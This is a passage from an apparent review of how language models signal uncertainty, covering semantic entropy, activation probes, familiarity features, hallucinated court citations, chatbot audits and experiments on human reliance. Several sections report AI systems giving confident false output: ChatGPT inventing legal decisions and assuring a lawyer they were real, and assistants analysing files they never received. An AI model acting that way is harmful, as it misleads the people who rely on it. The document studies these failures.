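$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

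If all ten answers mean Leeds, the entropy over meanings is 0, even if each answer is worded differently. The entropy over exact wordings would then be $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, the same as for ten different towns.

Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are now several generations old. Semantic entropy also sometimes groups answers incorrectly. When some answers gave a launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, it put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

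Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average semantic entropy of these answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

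Zollo and colleagues directly compared agreement with stated confidence and found that agreement was a much better indicator of how reliable these models' answers were. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.635, even with the best of ten prompts for eliciting it, while agreement with 100 further answers had an AUROC of 0.836.

Generating 100 extra answers takes too much computation for most uses. Zollo and colleagues therefore train a predictor of agreement that needs only one answer when in use. For each training question, the model answers twice, and the team records only whether the two answers agree. One pair is too little to estimate the rate of agreement, so the method pools many pairs with similar scores. Suppose 200 answers have a token probability near 0.9, and the second answer agrees with the first in 120 cases. Average agreement at that score is then about 60%, and the method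 replaces 0.9 with 0.6.

The method requires no record of which answers were right. It reduced the calibration error of token probability from 0.197 to 0.069, but left discrimination about the same. Training a new score on the model's activations instead raised AUROC to 0.708, still well below the 0.836 from repeated sampling. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only how well the score predicts agreement. Whether agreement predicts correctness has to be tested separately for each model and task.

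### Probes on hidden activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts whether its answer is right. To train one, a developer collects many answers, marks each as right or wrong, and records the activations from one or more layers. An even simpler method just subtracts one average from another. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer,

$$d = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{answerable}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{unanswerable})$$

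gives a direction $d$, and the score for a new question is the product $d\cdot h$. A low score means the activations look like those for unanswerable questions.

A probe can also run while the model is still writing. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, collected complete solutions to mathematics problems and labeled every position in each solution by whether the final answer was right. A probe trained on these labels estimates, after each token, the probability that the final answer will be right. If this estimate falls below a threshold, the model stops and abstains.

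The tests used two models, with about 4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller one, Phi-3, solved only 16% of competition problems. When the probe selected 10% of the problems to answer, 64% of those answers were right, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. Asking the models beforehand whether they could answer correctly helped little, and accuracy on the questions selected this way was often no higher than on all the questions.

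### Features for familiar names

An accurate probe shows that activations contain information about reliability, but not that this information affects what the model writes. Researchers have to change the activations to test whether it does.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for directions in a model's activations that distinguish known names from unknown ones. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. A basketball player, film, city or song counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, one direction responded to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another to the invented names "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

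The team then asked the model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every time, while removing that direction from its weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" direction for Wilson Brown made the model invent details about him. The directions came from the model before post-training, so learning to decline seems to have built on a signal already present from pretraining.

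Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit (a set of connected features in the activations) leads the model to respond that it has too little information. Features for familiar names suppress this circuit, so the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

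The circuit can misfire when a question pairs a familiar name with an unfamiliar fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some features for familiar names were active, and the model declined to answer once the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. A similar misfire might explain why Fan and colleagues found more guessing about obscure real works than about invented ones, but that connection is speculative.

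This evidence comes from few models and prompts. Anthropic studied one model with a handful of names, and says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. Ferrando and colleagues studied three small models and four kinds of name, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models. They strengthened a direction by adding a change about twice the size of the activations themselves. This shows that the direction can control refusals, but not that it normally does. The experiment that removed the direction is better evidence about its normal role.

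In some models the signal is present but has almost no effect. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested small language models, including the Polish family Bielik, on famous and invented athletes. A simple probe separated the two groups almost perfectly, even in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the models still wrote fluent biographies of the invented athletes. With the same prompts, Gemma 4 12B declined in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes, 28 of 42 obscure real ones and 7 of 42 well-known ones. The prompts therefore did not prevent a model from declining, and the difference probably comes from how developers trained the models.

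A developer could use the probe to block answers about unfamiliar names. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that such a rule would abstain more often on questions about obscure people and places. The rule would also miss errors like the one about Karpathy, because his name is familiar. Telling famous names from invented ones is much easier than telling which facts about a real person the model has learned.

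### How the signals perform on new kinds of question

Repeated sampling needs no training data, but using it to decide when to abstain still requires choosing a threshold. Probes and recalibrated scores are fitted to examples, so they may fail on questions unlike them.

Zollo and colleagues trained their predictor on mathematics problems in one group of languages and tested it on problems in another, using eight languages in total. They also tested how well it transferred between two sets of mathematics problems and among three sets of factual questions. The table gives the average calibration error after each kind of change.

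| Measure | New languages | New mathematics set | New factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Token probability | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, recalibrated using agreement | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Score learned from activations, then recalibrated | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The learned score remained better calibrated than stated confidence after every change. Recalibrated token probability did worse than the original version on new mathematics problems, much as temperature scaling had on Ovadia and colleagues' advertising data. Every measure did worst on factual questions. Even agreement among repeated answers, which needs no training, matched accuracy less closely on facts than on mathematics.

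Davidov and colleagues' probe also transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems. When trained on school problems, it did almost as well on competition problems as a probe trained on competition problems. The gap was slightly larger when the probe was trained on competition problems and tested on school problems, but the transferred probe still beat every alternative method. The two sets differ greatly in difficulty, but both contain mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, so these results are little evidence of how well the probe would transfer to law or medicine.

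Probes have transferred less well between less similar datasets. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect when vision-language models misread text in images. With the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe trained on charts, maps and web pages correctly chose whether to answer or abstain 76% of the time on new examples from the same dataset. It averaged only 54% on three other datasets, where agreement between samples reached 68% with a threshold chosen on the probe's training dataset. A probe trained on a much more varied dataset averaged 67% on datasets it had not seen, compared with 63% for agreement. Varied training data can evidently help a great deal, although with a second model, Gemma 3 12B, agreement still did slightly better than the same kind of probe.

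Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, compared ways to judge whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. Across four datasets, asking Qwen2.5-7B directly gave the right verdict 71% of the time. A direction calculated by subtracting averages was right 82.5% of the time on the dataset it came from, and its accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points on the others. Accuracy fell by 16.4 points for a small trained network and about 22 points for fine-tuning the model's weights, which left both methods slightly worse than asking the model.

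A likely reason is that flexible training picks up any cue that correlates with the right label, including cues peculiar to one dataset, whereas subtracting two averages leaves less room for this. But Luo and colleagues' trained network edited the model's activations instead of just reading them, so its failure is not direct evidence about ordinary probes. The simple direction also succeeded partly because the team set the threshold for each new dataset at the median score, which works when exactly half the questions are answerable, as they were here. In ordinary use nobody knows that share, and a threshold based on the wrong share would produce more errors or more needless abstentions.

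### Errors that are the same every time

All sampling methods treat a stable answer as a reliable one. If a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same wrong answer in every sample and look completely certain. Semantic entropy detects answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and Farquhar and colleagues say it is not designed to catch consistent errors like these.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They took the model's most likely answer to each question and sampled 15 more. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. They then tested how well each method could distinguish correct answers from self-consistent errors, and from errors where the samples varied. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

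| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Science probe combined with a second model's | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition on self-consistent errors, because their entropy is zero or close to it. Hardly any correct answer can look more certain, and some look less certain because their wording or level of detail varies, so the AUROC can fall below 0.5. The decline in the other methods is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. Even the activations distinguish these errors from correct answers less clearly, although the probes still did far better than chance.

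Tan and colleagues also compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of the total, and sampling would catch a smaller share. Farquhar and colleagues had inferred from the success of semantic entropy that arbitrary errors were a main kind of error, but that may be less true of larger models. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers more alike than the temperature of 1 used for semantic entropy, so some errors they counted as consistent might have varied at the higher setting.

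Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores. This improved detection in every model they tested. A second model with only 3 billion parameters helped a little, and larger ones helped more.

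A second model is less useful when both have learned the same misconception, which Tan and colleagues suggest as one possible cause of these errors. Both models may then repeatedly give the same wrong answer, and finding the error requires outside evidence, such as a reliable document.

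## Confident errors in everyday use

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the questions and marked every answer. In everyday use, people usually discover an error because it caused somebody trouble. By then, three separate failures have occurred: the system gave a wrong answer, it showed no doubt, and a person used the answer without checking it. Most records of everyday errors document only one or two of these failures.

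### Invented cases in court filings

Courts keep unusually good records of such errors, because the judge and the opposing lawyers can look up every case that a filing cites. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's summary in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned these decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, a New York federal judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

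All three failures are documented in this case. ChatGPT invented the decisions, and when one of the lawyers asked whether they were real, it replied that they were. The lawyers then filed them without finding the originals. The judge imposed the fine mainly because the lawyers defended the fake decisions after others had raised the problem.

The judge attached one fake opinion to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first imported the fake opinion's full text, with links to other fake cases. For a few days, a lawyer who used these databases to check whether the case was real could have found it there.

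Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, started a public tracker of such cases in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and had 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The total was about 712 at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*).

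The total varies by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin's tracker listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had attached warnings to 889 and Westlaw to 797. The legal data company Vaquill analysed the tracker's American entries in October 2026 and found 587 that involved lawyers, only 116 of which recorded a professional sanction. Most of the other American entries involved people representing themselves. Only 117 of the 587 named the AI tool, so the tracker is of little use for comparing tools. It is even less useful for learning whether a chatbot expressed doubt that the lawyer ignored.

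British counts have similar limits. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). In one, a barrister in a £16 million dispute relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. But the count also includes a police officer who asked Microsoft's Copilot for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep, which is misconduct by the officer, not a confident error by the software. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists more cases, from across the United Kingdom, but includes suspected and disputed ones.

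Some people may rely on a chatbot's answer without meaning to use one. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior Crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

### The missing denominator

An error rate is a number of errors divided by a number of opportunities to make one. The court trackers supply only the first number. If $N$ is the number of filings prepared with AI, $r$ the share of them that contain invented material, and $d$ the share of those that a court notices and writes about, then

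$$\text{recorded cases} = N \times r \times d$$

Suppose that people prepare 10,000 filings with AI in one year, 2% contain an invented citation, and courts record half of these. The tracker gains 100 cases. The next year, people prepare 50,000 filings with AI, 1% contain an invented citation, and courts again record half, so the tracker gains 250 cases. The number of new cases per year has risen by 150% although the error rate has halved. If judges have also become more alert and record 80%, the tracker gains 400 cases in the second year.

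AI use in law has grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at American law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The number of filings prepared with AI is much harder to establish. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an attempt to estimate it for four state courts. Among the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, the share showing signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. But a single detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. To get its estimate, the team calibrated detectors on filings from Charlotin's tracker, where AI use was fairly certain. The estimate may miss AI text that looks different from those filings.

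Even an exact figure for $N$ would not give the error rate of the AI systems, because $r$ depends on people's checking as well as on the software. If a lawyer deletes ten invented cases before filing, no tracker records them. Testing the software directly avoids this problem. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before answering. Those tools have probably changed since then.

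The tracker's recent counts are hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. If use kept growing, the share of AI-assisted filings that ended up in the tracker must have fallen even faster than the count.

But part of the decline may be due to a delay in finding cases. If the quarterly figures count cases by date of decision, they add up to 1,390 for 2026, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. The tracker had only about 712 in late December 2025, so it must have added more than 200 older decisions since then. The latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. Late additions could erase much of the drop from 462 to 376, but it would take more of them to offset the lower pace of the fourth quarter.

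Charlotin takes a relaxed view: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That is plausible given how many documents courts receive, but it's a judgement about harm to the courts. We can't infer much from it about how often a chatbot invents a case when someone asks for one. UNC Law Library is gloomier, concluding from the same kind of record that we see only the people who got caught.

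### The same questions every day

Researchers can calculate an error rate for everyday use by deciding in advance what to ask and keeping every answer. For ten weeks in 2026, the charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published that October, covers answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff annotated the answers by hand, checking accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency over time, and balance on civic questions.

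Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. The errors were more ordinary. Some chatbots presented outdated information, such as an old policy or figure, as current. Others gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations.

That last error shows misplaced confidence. The answer depends on where the person lives, which the question doesn't say, so the chatbot should ask or explain how the rules differ. If it states England's rule as if it applied everywhere, it will be right for most people who ask, since most of them live in England. Someone in Scotland would get the same confident answer and have no reason to suspect it.

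Full Fact also found a handful of clear failures of consistency, including one chatbot that abandoned a coherent answer. Someone who asks only once can't tell that the answer would be different on another day. Asking daily resembles the repeated sampling that Farquhar and colleagues used to detect guesses, although here an answer can also change because the company has updated the model or because new web pages have appeared. Neither method would detect an outdated figure that a chatbot repeats every time. Full Fact could catch such errors because it had written its own benchmark answers.

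Asking the questions daily improves on collecting examples because it can yield an error rate, though only for the 22 questions that the charity picked. Full Fact had previously reported, for instance, that Grok identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. That example shows that the error happened, but not how often Grok misidentifies videos. Asking for more weeks would show more precisely how steady the answers are, but would not cover any new subjects.

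A broader audit of health advice had a less reassuring result. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes 250 questions about vaccines, cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance put to five chatbots. The chatbots refused only two, a coverage of 99.2%, and answered the rest with consistent confidence and few caveats. About half the answers were problematic, so that tone gave users almost no help in telling good advice from bad. Open-ended questions produced a disproportionate share of the highly problematic answers. They are also common in real conversations, so an audit made up mostly of closed questions could make chatbots look more reliable than they are.

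Everyday questions can also be unfamiliar because of their language. Stanford HAI audited six commercial chatbots on news from six regional BBC services and found that they performed worse in Hindi. The chatbots relied heavily on English-language sources even for news in other languages, and those sources may report different figures.

These audits don't measure how many people acted on a wrong answer, because the questions came from researchers who planned to check the answers. The court records have the opposite limitation, since a case normally appears there only after someone has relied on the error. Neither source can show that a confident tone caused the reliance, because that requires an experiment.

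### Analyses of documents that never arrived

Tests with missing images by OpenAI and by Asadi and colleagues suggest that assistants will sometimes analyse a file they never received. Well-documented examples from ordinary users are scarce. *Diabolus Ex Machina* (Guinzburg, 2025) provides the closest one, in unedited screenshots of the writer's exchange with ChatGPT. She had asked it to help her choose which of her essays to link in a letter to a literary agent. It quoted lines she had not written and responded to links that did not work, and she gradually realised that it was not reading the essays. She had shared links instead of uploading files, but ChatGPT likewise commented on text it did not have.

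Guinzburg caught the error because she had written the essays. Someone who attaches a 60-page contract to avoid reading it is far less likely to notice, as Hetzscholdt points out in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay he published under Claude's name. The essay lists several ways a document can go missing without an error message: the upload fails, a scanned PDF contains no readable text, the file is cut off at a length limit, or a link leads to a login page.

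The essay asserts that this happens in "a meaningful share of cases", but the rates it cites come from tests such as OpenAI's, which measure what a model does once the content is missing. Estimating how often users receive an invented analysis also requires knowing how often files go missing and how often the model receives an error message when they do. If 1 upload in 1,000 failed silently and the model invented an analysis in 30% of those cases, 3 uploads in 10,000 would produce one. Companies could measure both rates from their own logs.

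The small number of published cases is poor evidence that the problem is rare, because some errors may leave nothing for an outsider to find. Anyone can look up a court citation and discover that the case was invented, but this may not be possible with an invented summary of a private contract.

### A fatal crash in 2018

Confident errors were a problem for deployed systems well before chatbots. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's data.

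The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed its response by one second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent sudden braking for false alarms.

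The changing labels were an internal sign of uncertainty, though a cruder one than the varying answers that reveal when a language model is guessing. The car did not relay this sign to the safety operator in the driver's seat, and its warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. She had spent much of the trip looking at her phone. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for doing too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works.

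This investigation separates the three failures more clearly than any court tracker can, because the car recorded its own processing and a camera recorded the operator. But it covers only one crash, so it doesn't show how often such software fails. Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months. When it resumed, it put two people in each car, and it changed the software to keep an object's history when the label changed and to brake without the built-in delay. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

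## Experiments on how people respond to AI confidence

To test whether a confident tone makes people rely on a wrong answer, researchers have to change the tone and keep the answer the same. Several teams have done this or have run related experiments that vary people's access to AI or the quality of its confidence scores. Three of the main experiments used text from real language models. The others used scripted, simulated or human-made advice, which gives researchers more control over when the advice is right but is less like asking a chatbot.

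### What people infer from a model's explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

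People could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may have enlarged this overestimate, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 55% right. But it doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' internal confidence distinguished them much better on the same questions.

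In the second experiment, with 179 people, the team prompted the models to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in responses of three lengths. The shortest gave only the answer and the phrase, and the longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People were more confident in an answer when the model expressed more certainty, but also when the response was longer. They were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with the longest responses (an AUROC of 0.54) than with the shortest (0.57).

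Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers where the two matched, such as an answer with low internal confidence that included the phrase "not sure". People's calibration and discrimination were both better in these ratings than with ordinary explanations. But nobody in the experiment used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence, and people might respond differently to one.

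Better estimates also didn't lead to better answers. After rating each multiple-choice answer, people gave their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two differed, people were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. So a warning that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who has no better answer. The experiment did not test whether such warnings would lead people to check another source or leave the question blank.

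### Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but"

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Phrases with almost the same meaning could therefore have quite different effects. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. The trivia task was also simulated, without real model answers.

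Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran a more realistic experiment. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, with small edits, and the team chose questions so that half the answers were wrong.

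Two groups saw hedges in half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The team chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
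| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Random hedges made people more accurate, probably because the AI was right only half the time, while people without it, almost all of whom searched the internet, were right about 74% of the time. Anything that made people trust this AI less was likely to help. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same hedges would probably have made people less accurate.

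Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording of a hedge matters, because only first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect on agreement and accuracy. This is weak evidence that wording matters, because the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. When the team compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group, it was the impersonal hedges that significantly reduced agreement, from 84.7% to 70.9%.

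First-person hedges lowered people's average rating of their willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a reason to avoid such hedges, even if they would make its users more accurate.

### Access to AI and saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also see advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose the questions so that this model would get them wrong, which it did almost every time.

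The first experiment queried the model live, and the later ones used saved answers from it. In the fifth experiment (called Study 4), the advice appeared automatically instead of on request. Studies 2 to 4 paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer and took 10 cents for a wrong one, while "I don't know" earned nothing. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

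| Study | No payment, no AI | No payment, AI | Payment, no AI | Payment, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, people with no AI were right 27.5% of the time and people with AI 9.2% of the time. The AI must therefore have replaced some right answers as well as filling in blanks. Study 2 also measured confidence, which without payment averaged 29.6 out of 100 for people with no AI and 75.9 for people with it.

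The payments made people with AI more careful. In Study 3, which reminded people of the payments before each question, they asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They also declined more often, though far less often than people without AI. At these rates, people with AI would lose an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, and people without it about 3 cents. The team had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payments on declining, but none of the three experiments showed this.

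Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. Their confidence data also fit a simpler explanation, that people mistakenly believed the advice. When rewards and penalties are equal, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. People who had both AI advice and payments reported an average confidence of 73.5. If that figure is read as a probability, most of them had good reason to answer by their own estimate.

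Participants also had little reason to suspect that the advice was nearly always wrong. When the team put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the hardest one wrong but were often right on the others. The experiments therefore show how readily people accept a wrong answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. The questions were all of one kind, and very little money was at stake.

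### Confidence labels on logic puzzles

Scripted advice lets researchers vary correctness and confidence separately. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered each puzzle alone. They then saw advice from a supposed AI, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer.

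The advice was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. The confidence label matched whether the advice was right on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five. Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched, but by only 2 points when it was reversed.

Fregosi and colleagues call these two conditions calibrated and miscalibrated, but calibration is a property of a set of answers, and every participant used a single system that produced both kinds of label. The result shows that people tend to take labels at face value, but not how they would treat a system that was always overconfident, whose labels they might learn to ignore. The two conditions also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap.

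Wrong advice misled people more often when it came with a high-confidence label. The team's score for giving up a right answer in favour of wrong advice was 0.46 with a high-confidence label and 0.14 with a low-confidence one. Both scores are below 1, which means that more people kept their right answer than gave it up. A low-confidence label on right advice had a larger effect. The score for keeping a wrong answer despite right advice was about 6 with a low-confidence label and about 0.5 with a high-confidence one, so people mostly ignored right advice when it was labelled low-confidence.

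As with the hedges Kim and colleagues tested, people found the system less appealing when it expressed doubt. They rated the usefulness of high-confidence advice at 2.48 on a four-point scale and that of low-confidence advice at 1.87. Whether the confidence label suited the advice made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09).

### When exaggerated confidence helps

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found evidence that making advice sound more confident can improve people's decisions, as it could if people ignore good advice because it sounds unsure. Participants answered questions with two possible answers about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, or a person's income level based on census data. They marked their choice and confidence on a sliding scale, then saw the advice on the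 same scale and could move their marker.

The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was roughly calibrated and about 80% accurate, and the team told people this accuracy figure. People still left their response unchanged about half the time, so the team modelled first whether a person would react to the advice, and then how much they would change their answer. The team used this model to find the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers.

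Let $A$ be the log-odds of the advice, which is positive for one answer and negative for the other. The displayed confidence is

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the confidence stays the same. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, 60% confidence appears as 80%, and 90% appears as 96%. The recommended answer never changes. The best setting had a large $\beta$, which makes even low-confidence advice appear fairly confident, so that more people react to it.

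The team recruited 50 new people per task and showed half of them the original confidence and half the exaggerated version. Final accuracy was higher with exaggeration on nearly every task. In a repeat with British participants, the gain was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

This only works if the advice is usually better than the person's own judgement. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the advice, $h$ the accuracy of people's first answers, and $s$ the share of disagreements in which they switch to the advice. With two possible answers, one side is right in every disagreement. If people switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, it changes their accuracy by

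$$s\,\bigl[P(\text{advice right, person wrong}) - P(\text{advice wrong, person right})\bigr] = s\,(a-h)$$

Exaggerated confidence increases switching ($s$). For paintings, the advice was 90% accurate and people's first answers about 64%, so ten points more switching adds about 2.6 points of accuracy. For census data, where the advice was 78% accurate and first answers 70%, it adds only 0.8 points. If the advice were right 50% of the time and people 70%, it would lower accuracy by 2 points. This fits Vodrahalli and colleagues' finding that gains were larger on the tasks with more accurate advice. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, the advice was almost always wrong, so making it more persuasive could only have reduced accuracy.

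Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it isn't ready for practical use. They didn't study experts or changes in behaviour over time, and participants never learned which answers were right. Someone who repeatedly found that advice shown with 96% confidence was wrong might start to discount all the advice, including advice that was 96% likely to be right.

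### Why calibrated confidence can still mislead

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, give a theoretical reason why calibrated confidence may not be enough. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient, and a classifier estimates the probability that treatment will help. The doctor also has an opinion, perhaps based on information the classifier doesn't have. They argue that a rational doctor will never become less willing to treat because the classifier's confidence or the doctor's own confidence goes up. They prove that in some situations every rule of this kind is worse than the best possible rule, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

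An invented example with 250 patients shows how this can happen. The table gives the number who would benefit from treatment.

| Doctor's opinion | Classifier gives 40% | Classifier gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 20 of 100 | 40 of 50 |
| Favourable | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

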